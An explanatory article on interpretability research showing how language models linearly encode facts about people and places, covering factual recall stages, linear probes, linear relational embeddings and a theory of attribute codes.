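# How language models linearly encode the attributes of people and places

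## How a language model's internal vectors come to hold facts about a person or place

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. It turns the text it receives into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and then does arithmetic on them. When the text names a person or place, the vector at the name comes to carry facts about them, such as an occupation, a birthplace, a birth year or a latitude. Researchers can recover many of these facts by taking a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, and they describe attributes recovered this way as linearly encoded. The two main ways to find the weights are linear relational embedding, which derives them from the model's own computation, and probing, which fits them to known answers, such as the true coordinates of cities.

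Researchers in this field divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of Miles Davis (the subject), "plays the instrument" (the relation) and "trumpet" (the object). "Trumpet" is then the value of one of Davis's attributes, the instrument he plays.

### From a prompt to the next word

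Suppose a model receives the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Assume each word here is one token, so the prompt has four positions. A lookup table replaces each token with a starting vector, called its embedding. From then on, each position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which the rest of the network reads from and adds to. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta that *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines, each of these vectors has 4,096 coordinates.

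The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with eight billion parameters. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of the two adds its output to the running vector:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, unroll this equation: the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the sum of everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalization, as most accounts do.)

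Attention moves information between positions through parallel units called heads. For each position, a head compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vector at every position it can access, and gives more weight to positions that match better. It then adds up the "value" vectors from those positions using these weights, transforms the sum, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

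In models that write from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The vector at "Davis" is therefore the same whether the text goes on to mention an instrument, a birthplace or a spouse, so any fact about Davis that reaches the answer through this vector must already be in it when the model processes the later words. This is why researchers read facts at the last token of a name. The subject representation is the residual-stream vector at that token, at a stated layer.

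In the last step, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position, "the", by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary held only "trumpet", "piano" and "guitar", with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

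### Enrichment, and the three stages of recall

The standard account of how "trumpet" gets from the name to the final position dates from 2023 and is based on models that are now small and old, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). It has three stages. Early and middle layers add facts to the vector at the last token of the name, a process known as enrichment. In the Davis example, Hernandez and colleagues describe the vector as coming to hold the trumpet along with other facts, such as his birth in Alton, Illinois. Meanwhile, the relation, "plays the", reaches the final position. Attention heads there then extract the attribute that fits the relation.

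Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, developed this account by disabling parts of the computation on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. To see what the name's vector held, they applied the model's final scoring step at intermediate layers and listed the top 50 tokens. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured the share of the 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share climbed towards 50% in the later layers at the last token of the name, well above the share at other positions. In GPT-2, the embedding with the highest share among a name's tokens averaged only 19%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero reduced the share by about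 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

The measure is loose. A word from a Wikipedia paragraph need not be an attribute, and GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The scoring step is also only an approximate decoder for early layers, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence for the other two stages depends less on that step. When they blocked the final position from attending to the name over a window of middle or upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the effect appearing at earlier layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the final position first.

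To test extraction, they checked whether the update that attention writes to the final position had the model's answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, compared with 31.3% for updates from the MLPs. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about thousandth on average in the name's own vector, so the attention heads do more than copy whatever is most prominent there.

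Research on newer models keeps this outline but complicates most of the details. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, still describe the stages as the view that mechanistic studies converge on. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, add that several mechanisms, at the subject, relation and final positions, make additive contributions to the answer.

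The largest revision concerns enrichment. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) copied the vectors at the name from one layer into every higher layer, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 of 36 in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They then searched for the layers the computation needs by giving the other layers vectors from a different name (for instance, Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel). The answer nearly always needed several layers, but 33% of the sets they found in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. In about 80% of cases, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact is stored in one MLP, though nobody has shown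 that a model uses the second set in an undisturbed run.

Most of that study's prompts put the relation before the name ("The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is"), so the name's vector could already reflect the question. In Llama, the computation ended at later layers when the order was reversed. The finished vector was also often not enough by itself to produce the answer. When the researchers inserted it at all the later layers but left another person's vectors in the earlier ones, Llama missed the answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. The final position apparently also draws on earlier versions of the subject representation, which a readout at one layer can miss.

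The evidence for the extraction stage has held up better. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts that begin with a year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They identified the attention heads whose attention to the last token of the name changes most with the relation, and deleted what those heads carried from that token to the final position. This overturned 52–67% of previously correct answers across four models of seven or eight billion parameters, compared with 8–12% for comparable random heads. The year also changed the vector at the name. When they copied that vector from a run with one year into a run with another, the score for the first year's answer rose and the score for the second year's fell, while scores for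 other clubs or offices hardly changed. They also found a second route, in which information about the year reaches the final position without passing through the name's vector, and the upper MLPs use it to favor one answer.

The split between attention and MLPs varies by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models store factual associations more in attention than in the MLPs, unlike GPT-based ones. The layers and token positions that matter seem more consistent across models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that the early-to-middle layers at the last token of the name and the late layers at the answer position also matter most in models that fill in blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. In a similar model, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026)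 traces the early site to a block of layers that works only as a whole. No single MLP had an effect above about 0.03, while first-layer attention and the next eight MLPs together recovered 0.94.

### Reading a number out of a vector

A linear readout multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

readout = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the coordinates, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is the constant. Suppose an invented model has vectors with three coordinates, and its readout for birth year has weights 12, 4 and 12 and constant 1900. If the vector at "Davis" is (2, −1, 0.5), the readout gives 24 − 4 + 6 + 1900 = 1926, the year he was born. If the vector for the pianist Herbie Hancock is (3, −2, 1), the same weights and constant give 36 − 8 + 12 + 1900 = 1940, the year Hancock was born.

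If Davis's vector moves to (3, −4, 0.5), the readout gives 36 − 16 + 6 + 1900, which is still 1926. Moving the vector at right angles to the readout's direction doesn't change the result, so the same vector can also encode other attributes, each with its own weights. To choose among categories, such as instruments, one computes a weighted sum for each option and picks the option with the highest. A linear relational embedding produces a whole output vector in the same way, using one weighted sum for each coordinate.

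A linear readout can't extract some information, whatever weights it uses. Suppose an attribute holds for the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It can be decoded by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign. But for a linear readout with constant b, the two values in each pair add up to 2b, so no weights and constant can make both values positive for the first pair and both negative for the second.

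In a real model, nobody knows the weights in advance, so a simple model called a probe learns them from examples. For birth years, a researcher collects the subject representations of many people, pairs each with the true year, and computes the weights and constant that minimize the squared errors. The language model stays unchanged.

How well a probe fits the people it was fitted to proves very little. With three weights and a constant, it can usually match any four birth years exactly, including made-up ones, and with 4,096 coordinates it can do so for 4,097 people. Researchers therefore score a probe on held-out entities, which are people or places not used in the fitting. The split has to be between entities, not just between prompts, because otherwise Davis could appear on both sides in different sentences, and the probe could succeed by using features that identify him. Barez and colleagues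 also ask for control tasks, which test how much a probe can learn without relying on real structure in the vectors, and for results across several random seeds and data splits.

For numerical attributes the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

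Suppose three held-out musicians were born in 1910, 1930 and 1950, and a probe predicts 1915, 1925 and 1950. The squared errors sum to 50. The mean year is 1930 and the squared distances from it sum to 800, so R² is 1 − 50/800, or about 0.94. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the mean every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. Even with an R² of 0.75, the typical error is half the standard deviation of the true values. The score also depends on the sample, because errors of 20 years barely lower R² among figures from three millennia of history but lower it a lot among people born in one century.

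### Present, linearly available, used

A good score on held-out people supports one particular claim, and it is easy to slide from that claim to a neighbouring one.

The weakest claim is that the information is present in the vector, which doesn't show that the model learned it. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the input to a deterministic model already constrains the vectors that follow. If a vector still identifies the name "Miles Davis", a decoder with access to an encyclopedia could return his birth year, 1926, even if the language model had never learned it. Barez and colleagues raise the same worry about elaborate probes, which may compute a property themselves instead of finding it in the vector.

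A stronger claim is that a linear readout can recover the information. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, define this to mean that, for a given model, place in the network, attribute and set of inputs, some choice of weights and a constant predicts the attribute with an average error below a stated tolerance. This rules out the encyclopedia, because a weighted sum cannot store one. The information may still be present when no linear readout meets the tolerance, as in the example with the two signs.

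The third claim is that the model uses the encoding. To establish this, Lee and colleagues require an intervention in which changing the vector during a run changes the model's output in the corresponding way. Even a highly accurate probe cannot establish this claim, because fitting a probe involves only the vector and the label, not what the later layers do.

A parcel label illustrates the difference between information being present, being linearly available, and being used. The label gives the weight in grams, and a linear formula (divide by 1,000) converts it to kilograms. But the courier charges the same price for every parcel, so printing a different weight doesn't change the price. The tracking number may lead to the sender's address, but the address isn't linearly available because finding it requires the courier's database.

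Such gaps occur in real systems. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026). Language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require.

Whether the model uses an encoded fact also depends on the prompt. In "Miles Davis plays the", a readout may well return 1926 from the vector at "Davis", but the year need not affect the answer, "trumpet". In "Miles Davis was born in the year", the vector at "Davis" and the readout are the same, but the answer is now the year, so later layers may use the year encoded in that vector.

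## Reading an attribute with one linear map per relation

Linear relational embedding is older than large language models. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000; journal version 2001) represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying the relation's matrix by the subject's vector should give a vector close to the object's.

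Paccanaro and Hinton's simplest example is arithmetic on the ten digits, with counting that wraps round from 9 to 0. If the digits sit 36 degrees apart on a circle, with 4 at 144 degrees, the relation "plus 3" is the matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees. It takes 4 to 252 degrees, the position of 7, and works for the other nine digits too. Paccanaro and Hinton adjusted all the vectors and matrices together on 70 of the 90 possible facts, without specifying this layout. The vectors ended up on an equivalent circle, and the model got all 90 facts right.

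The training needs some care. If the only goal is to bring each product close to the right object, the vectors can all shrink to zero, where every distance is zero too. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore treated the product as a noisy copy of one of the concept vectors, and maximized the probability that it was a copy of the right one. For a subject a, a relation R and a correct object b, this probability is

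exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) ÷ (sum of exp(−‖Ra − v‖²) over all concept vectors v)

It rises when the product moves towards the right answer and away from the wrong ones.

The method also worked on family relationships. Two family trees of 12 people each give 112 facts about relations such as father, aunt and nephew. With vectors of only three coordinates, the system correctly completed 12 facts that the researchers had left out of training. In one run they withheld both facts naming the aunts of a boy called Colin, and the system still identified both women. Hinton's earlier neural network for the same task typically made an error or two when just four facts were missing. The method needs a separate matrix for every relation, and the number of entries in each matrix grows with the square of the vector's length.

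Here the researchers chose the linear form in advance and trained the vectors to fit it. Nobody trains language models this way, so it's an open question whether their mapping from subject to object is even approximately linear.

### Extracting the map from the model

Hernandez and colleagues derive the map from the model itself. They treat everything the model does between the name and the answer as one function, F. Its input, s, is the subject representation at a chosen layer, and its output is the vector at the last position after the last layer. The rest of the prompt stays fixed. In "Miles Davis plays the", s is the vector at "Davis", and F(s) is the final vector at "the", which gives "trumpet" the highest score.

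F passes through many nonlinear layers, but any smooth function looks linear from close up. Around one particular subject representation s₀, the first-order Taylor expansion is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian of F at s₀. The entry in its row i and column j says how fast coordinate i of the output changes when coordinate j of the input changes slightly. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so J has more than 16 million entries. Multiplying out the brackets gives

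F(s) ≈ Js + [F(s₀) − Js₀]

This map multiplies s by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Mathematicians call such a map affine and reserve "linear" for maps without the constant, but most of the interpretability literature uses "linear" for both.

An expansion around Miles Davis guarantees nothing about Cat Stevens. Suppose, though, that the model handles all musicians with roughly the same affine formula, plus some deviation that varies from one to the next. If the deviations and their slopes average out to zero, the average over several musicians recovers the formula. Hernandez and colleagues average over eight examples, s₁ to s₈:

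W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

When they compute the Jacobian at one example, they put the other seven before it as completed statements, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument than with another plausible word. To read a new musician's instrument, they compute Ws + b, apply the model's scoring step to the result, and take the top token. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which this token matches the full model's top token.

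The main difference from a probe is that this procedure does not fit the map to a set of labels. Fitting a probe ignores the later layers, whereas the Jacobian captures only what affects the final vector, at least for small changes.

### Why the slope needs scaling

In practice the averaged Jacobian underestimates how much the output changes with the input. A function with one input shows how this can happen. Let F(s) = tanh(s), an S-shaped curve that is steep at 0 and flattens out on both sides, and take s = 1 and s = −1 as the examples. F is about 0.76 at s = 1 and −0.76 at s = −1, and its slope is 0.42 at both points. The two tangent lines are 0.42s + 0.34 and 0.42s − 0.34, so the averaged map is 0.42s, which predicts 0.42 at s = 1 instead of 0.76. The curve rises by 1.52 over the distance of 2 between the points, an average slope of 0.76, but both tangents are taken where the curve has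 already flattened. Multiplying the averaged slope by 1.81 corrects the prediction at both points.

W also seems to underestimate changes in F in GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues compared the actual change in F between pairs of subjects with the change W predicts. The actual change was about 2.5 times as large for the sports that athletes play, 3.1 times for the broader class an object belongs to, 4.2 times for the capitals of countries and 4.3 times for a relation called "name birthplace". They attribute part of the mismatch to layer normalization, which rescales vectors on the way in and out, so the Jacobian can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong.

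Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

They use one β per model, 2.25 for GPT-J. Averaged over all the relations they tested, faithfulness rose from 0.43 without scaling (β = 1) to 0.59 at β = 2.25, then fell slowly to 0.52 at β = 5. At β = 0, the map returns the same token for every subject, and faithfulness was still 0.17.

It may seem odd that making part of a vector longer should change which token comes out on top. Rohweder and colleagues explain this by rearranging the formula:

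LRE(s) = mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of [Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

The first term is the average output for the eight examples, and it is the same for every subject. Only the second term depends on the subject, so when it is too small relative to the first, the map gives the same answer for nearly every subject.

This rearrangement requires β to scale the subtracted part of b as well as W. Rohweder and colleagues scale both, whereas Hernandez and colleagues scale only W. In the tanh example, the two methods give the same result because the two points are equally far from zero on opposite sides. If the curve is shifted to F(s) = tanh(s − 10), with examples at 9 and 11, the averaged map is 0.42s − 4.2. Scaling only the slope by 1.81 gives 0.76s − 4.2, which predicts about 4.2 at s = 11, where the true value is 0.76. Scaling both parts gives 0.76(s − 10), which is right at both points. In a language model,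 the two versions differ by a fixed vector that is the same for every subject. Rohweder and colleagues also choose β separately for each relation.

### Which facts the maps recover

Hernandez and colleagues assembled 47 relations with more than 10,000 subject–object pairs. Twenty-six are factual, eight concern common sense (such as the color of a fruit), six are linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb) and seven concern biases (such as the gender a model associates with an occupation). They tested GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, and scored the maps only on facts that the model got right, which for GPT-J left about half of the factual pairs. For each relation, they chose the layer at which to read the subject, and they averaged the results over 24 random draws of the eight examples.

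In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The table shows relations about people and places for which the map did at least moderately well. The third column gives the average number of test facts that GPT-J answered correctly.

| Relation | Distinct answers in the dataset | Test facts | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country → largest city | 24 | 16 | 0.92 |
| Country → capital | 24 | 16 | 0.88 |
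| Country → language | 14 | 15 | 0.88 |
| Athlete → sport | 5 | 244 | 0.76 |
| Person → native language | 30 | 720 | 0.65 |
| Person → university | 69 | 41 | 0.64 |
| Lead singer → band | 21 | 13 | 0.64 |
| Person → instrument | 6 | 238 | 0.59 |
| Landmark → continent | 5 | 798 | 0.56 |
| President → birth year | 15 | 11 | 0.54 |
| Person → occupation | 31 | 132 | 0.49 |

Rewording the prompt had little effect on faithfulness, which stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 for capitals over four wordings, between 0.78 and 0.81 for sports over three, and between 0.41 and 0.46 for occupations. Rohweder and colleagues measured a similar 87.5% for capitals in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. For some relations, such as companies and their chief executives, the maps almost never match the model.

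Each country test covers only 16 countries, so one more error lowers the score by about six points. The result for capitals is still more impressive than the one for sports. A map that always gave the same answer could score quite well on five sports, but it would get only one capital right, because every country has a different one. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns of a related effect, in which the model and the map both repeatedly default to the same token and their agreement inflates faithfulness.

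The scoring also counts only the first token of the answer. Many of the dataset's 69 universities have names that begin with "University of", so the 69 names have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, and part of the 0.64 in the table comes from producing the word "University". The 15 birth years of presidents have nine different first tokens between them. LLaMA's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so "1" is the correct first token for all of these birth years, and Hernandez and colleagues left the year relations out for that model.

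The "name birthplace" relation concerns the country that a model associates with a first name, so Hernandez and colleagues list it among the biases. Its subjects are 31 first names that don't refer to particular people, and there are eight possible answers. Its faithfulness of 0.92 therefore isn't evidence that models linearly encode where people were born. The dataset has no relation for the birthplaces of known people.

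Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on the same 47 relations with eight examples each and got a mean faithfulness of only 0.41. They compare the map's answer with the correct answer instead of the model's, and the formula they give has no scaling factor β, so their result is probably better compared with the unscaled 0.43 that Hernandez and colleagues report.

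Relations with high faithfulness in one model tend to have high faithfulness in the others. Across relations, GPT-J's faithfulness scores correlate at 0.85 with GPT-2-XL's and at 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's.

### What simpler maps miss

Hernandez and colleagues compared the method with four simpler ones to find out which of its parts matter. All four simpler methods were less faithful in each of the four categories of relation.

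Two baselines leave out the matrix. The identity baseline applies the model's scoring step directly to the subject representation, as if the name's vector were already the answer's vector. The translation baseline first adds a constant vector, the average difference between output and input over the examples. Researchers used the same kind of arithmetic on older word vectors, where adding one fixed offset to a country's vector gives its capital's vector. The translation baseline's weaker results suggest that a relation usually has to select and rearrange parts of the subject representation, which a fixed offset can't do.

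Another baseline applies the full method to the name's embedding, before any layer has processed it. If the name's spelling were enough to determine the attribute, this should work nearly as well as the original method. It scores low, which indicates that the maps depend on enrichment by the layers.

The last method is a linear regression from subject representation to output vector, trained on eight examples. It is the closest to a probe. Its failure is unsurprising because eight pairs of vectors give no information about most of the 4,096 directions in which an input can vary, whereas each Jacobian describes how the output responds to a change in any of them. The comparison therefore shows that Jacobians make better use of a few examples, but it doesn't test regression with many. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that trained affine maps score well above a guess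 at the most common answer when there are far more subjects per relation.

Another possible explanation is that the vector at the name already reflects the question, because the example statements come before the name. Hernandez and colleagues tested this by applying maps estimated with such prompts to subject representations from prompts that contained only the name. The results were similar, so the vector must encode the attribute before the model receives a question.

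Faithfulness also depends on the layer the map reads from. For sports, GPT-J's maps work from about layer 7 to layer 17, and then faithfulness collapses. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the vector at the name encodes both the person's attributes and the next token, and that next-token information dominates in late layers. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the token after the name is "plays", which doesn't identify the sport. They tested this explanation with prompts in which the answer immediately follows the name ("LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis", "Lionel Messi"). Faithfulness then kept improving in the late layers, consistent with the explanation.

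### The attribute lens

A map for one relation can read that attribute from any vector in the model, whatever the text is about. Hernandez and colleagues call this an attribute lens. They apply the map to the vector at each position and layer, then apply the scoring step and display the most likely object. In one example, GPT-J processes the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley was an American senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. The lenses for sports and universities both produce strong candidates from the same vectors, although the prompt mentions neither subject.

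They then used the lens on prompts meant to make the model state a falsehood. One kind of prompt gives a false sentence twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then begins it a third time. The other kind gives the false sentence once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each kind, all based on facts that GPT-J gets right without the distracting text. The table shows how often the true answer ranked first, or in the top three, in the model's output and in the lens's reading of the vector at the last mention of the subject.

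| | True answer first | True answer in first three |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model's output | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| "Repeat exactly", model's output | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| "Repeat exactly", attribute lens | 0.63 | 0.78 |

So the vector at "England" usually still encodes London while the model is writing Oslo. This fits the account of recall in stages, since the model can copy a word from earlier in the prompt without using the facts attached to the name. However, the output also contains a fair amount of the same evidence. When the model repeated a falsehood, the truth was among its three most likely tokens in 41% of cases. The test also covers only falsehoods that the prompt supplied, about facts the model was known to have, with the right lens already chosen. It provides little evidence about errors in which the model never learned the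 fact.

### Running the map backwards

A relation's map takes a city's vector to the name of its country. One might also want the reverse, a direction in the city's vector that means "located in France". Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, obtain such directions by inverting the map. If o = Ws + b, then

s = W⁻¹(o − b)

They put in the output vectors for France from the training prompts, average the results, and rescale the average to length 1. They call this direction a linear relational concept. To classify a new city, they use each country's direction as the weights of a linear readout and choose the country with the highest score.

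An exact inverse of W works badly because it amplifies small errors. W stretches its input strongly along some directions and hardly at all along most others, and inverting it divides by the amount of stretch. If W multiplies one direction by 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 10 in the reconstructed input. Chanin and colleagues therefore keep only the 192 directions with the most stretch, which in Llama-2-7B discards over 95% of the dimensions. Hernandez and colleagues use the same kind of inverse to edit subject representations.

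Chanin and colleagues can relax several of the original constraints because they never need the map to produce a token. They drop β, since rescaling to length 1 would cancel it. They average over all tokens of the object so that "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton" can be told apart. They take the object's vector from layer 21 of Llama-2-7B instead of the last layer. The evaluation excludes relations in which every subject has its own object, such as capitals, because there would be no second country on which to test a direction for Paris.

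The method classified 81% of test subjects correctly in Llama-2-7B, averaged over the remaining relations. A linear support vector machine, a standard trained classifier, reached 73%, and averaging the vectors of the training cities for each country reached 70%. Accuracy was 74% with the first token and the last layer, as in the original method, so most of the gain over the support vector machine comes from the relaxed constraints.

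In GPT-J, the Jacobian-based method averaged 81% and the support vector machine 75%, but the advantage is doubtful. When Chanin and colleagues weighted every test subject equally instead of every relation, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the support vector machine did better in two of five random splits. The difference also shrank in Llama-2-7B, to about two to four points, but remained significant. This suggests the method helps most in relations with few examples, where Jacobians should have an advantage over training.

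When Chanin and colleagues estimated maps from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example had a different object from the one of interest and 31% if it had the same object, even though a matching example seems the obvious choice (such as a French city for the direction "located in France"). They suspect that a different object has some regularizing effect, but say that they don't yet understand it.

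### Dropping the constant

Paccanaro and Hinton used matrices without a constant vector. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) tested whether language models need one by comparing the full map with the averaged Jacobian alone, Ws. They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, covering word forms, word meanings and encyclopedic facts.

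For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, the constant made little difference. Faithfulness in GPT-J was 90% without the constant and 95% with it. For the other relations, faithfulness was 40% without the constant and 61% with it. These figures are somewhat inflated because Xia and Kalita report the best of several layers.

Their comparison across languages in Llama-7B further separates the two cases. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the colors of things, the matrix alone scored 19% and the full map 70%, while adding the constant to the subject representation without the matrix scored 45%. The constant may matter more for colors because it moves the output from the word for a thing towards color words in general, whereas a plural is largely a variant of the word already in the vector.

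Facts about people and places resemble the colors in this respect, since an attribute such as "trumpet" isn't a form of the name "Miles Davis". But the constant alone isn't enough to produce the right attribute. Rohweder and colleagues removed the subject-dependent part from maps for OLMo-3-7B, leaving only the constant. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the full map produced 12 of the capitals and the constant produced none. For 24 athletes, the full map produced the right sport 22 times and the constant six times.

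## Many attributes in one vector, and what the fitted maps pick out

In the Bill Bradley example, one map extracts a sport and another extracts a university from the same vectors, so those vectors must somehow encode the two attributes separately. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), gives a mathematical account of how this could work, in which the vector for a person is a sum with one term per attribute, and a small network selects the term needed to answer the prompt.

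### A sum of attribute codes

The theory starts from a simplified task with N subjects and R relations, where every subject is a single token. Given a subject and a relation, the model must output the right attribute. All the relations share one pool of N attributes, and within a relation each subject has a different attribute. The facts are random, so one doesn't help predict another. Sharing the pool makes the task harder because the same city could be one person's birthplace and another's place of death, and the model has to distinguish the two relations.

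Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer can get all N × R facts right if its vectors have length

d = 6R log₂N + 1

and its MLP has a width of order R log N. In their construction, each attribute has a code of 6 log₂N entries, each of them 1 or −1. Since k such entries can form 2ᵏ different codes, log₂N entries would be just enough to tell N attributes apart. Using six times as many makes it possible to keep every pair of codes well separated. A subject's vector consists of the codes of its R answers laid end to end, plus one coordinate reserved for the relation.

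Much shorter codes are enough to show the mechanism. Take two relations, birthplace and instrument, and four attributes: Alton (1, 1), Chicago (1, −1), trumpet (−1, 1) and piano (−1, −1). Miles Davis, a trumpeter from Alton, has the vector

(1, 1, −1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 1, 0)

and Herbie Hancock, a pianist from Chicago, has (1, −1, −1, −1, 0). The vector for "birthplace" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the one for "instrument" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 2).

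If the question is which instrument Davis plays, attention adds his vector to the relation's, giving (1, 1, −1, 1, 2). The MLP then assigns each block of two entries a penalty p, which is twice the gap between the block's number and the relation's number. Here p is 2 for the first block and 0 for the second. Each entry v becomes

max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

With p = 0, this returns v unchanged. With p = 2, it returns 0, because v is always 1 or −1. The birthplace block therefore becomes (0, 0), the instrument block stays (−1, 1), and the MLP adds the two blocks. The dot product of the sum, (−1, 1), with each code gives scores of 2 for trumpet, 0 for Alton and piano, and −2 for Chicago.

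The choice of block is nonlinear, but once the relation is fixed, the map from subject to answer is linear. For instruments, it copies the third and fourth coordinates. The Jacobian is the same at Davis as at Hancock, so a linear relational embedding estimated from one musician would be exact for all of them. There is no reason to expect trained models to put each attribute in its own coordinates, but a linear readout doesn't require this. If all the vectors were rotated, the coordinates would mix, but a suitably rotated matrix would still recover each attribute.

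Attention can also select the right block. A second construction has no MLP and uses slightly longer vectors, with one attention head per relation to copy the block. This is closer to the standard account of recall, in which attention heads extract the attribute.

### Facts in the vectors or in the weights

The older theory treats the weights as a key-value memory. A unit in the MLP responds to a particular combination of subject and relation (the key) and writes the corresponding answer (the value). The subject's vector then only has to identify the subject, so it can be random. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2025) proves that the capacity of such memories grows in proportion to their number of parameters.

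For comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues give a key-value construction that needs on the order of N × R units for N subjects and R relations, or one per fact. With 4,096 subjects and eight relations, that is 32,768 units. The sum-of-codes design handles the same facts with vectors of 577 coordinates, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 48 coordinates.

This doesn't make the model much smaller overall, because the facts are now in the table of 4,096 vectors, which contains about 2.4 million numbers. The model now looks up most of its parameters instead of computing with them.

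A real language model can't keep Davis's attributes in its embedding table, because his name has more than one token and each token also appears in other people's names. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the two pictures can be combined. Enrichment may work by key-value lookup, and the sum of codes would then describe the enriched vector from which the relation selects.

Even an efficient code runs out of space when questions chain relations, as in "the mother of the wife of". With 16 relations, a subject has 16 answers one step away, 256 two steps away and 65,536 four steps away. To answer in a single pass, the constructions need either a vector long enough for all of these or an MLP with about one unit per fact. The model avoids this problem if it writes down the intermediate person, because it can then look up that person's own vector.

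### What training finds

The theorem's construction proves only that a solution exists, so Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with between two and 16 relations. Vectors of 128 coordinates were enough to memorize every fact, even with 16 relations, for which the construction uses 1,153. When they fixed the subject vectors at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the model, memorizing 16 relations took 512 coordinates. In another test with eight relations, the vector length needed for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors were trained, but roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the vectors were fixed and the MLP had constant width.

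The trained vectors also had the predicted structure. Linear maps fitted on some subjects recovered the attributes of other subjects almost perfectly from the trained vectors, but did no better than chance on the fixed random vectors. Since the facts were random, the maps' success couldn't have come from regularities such as French-sounding names.

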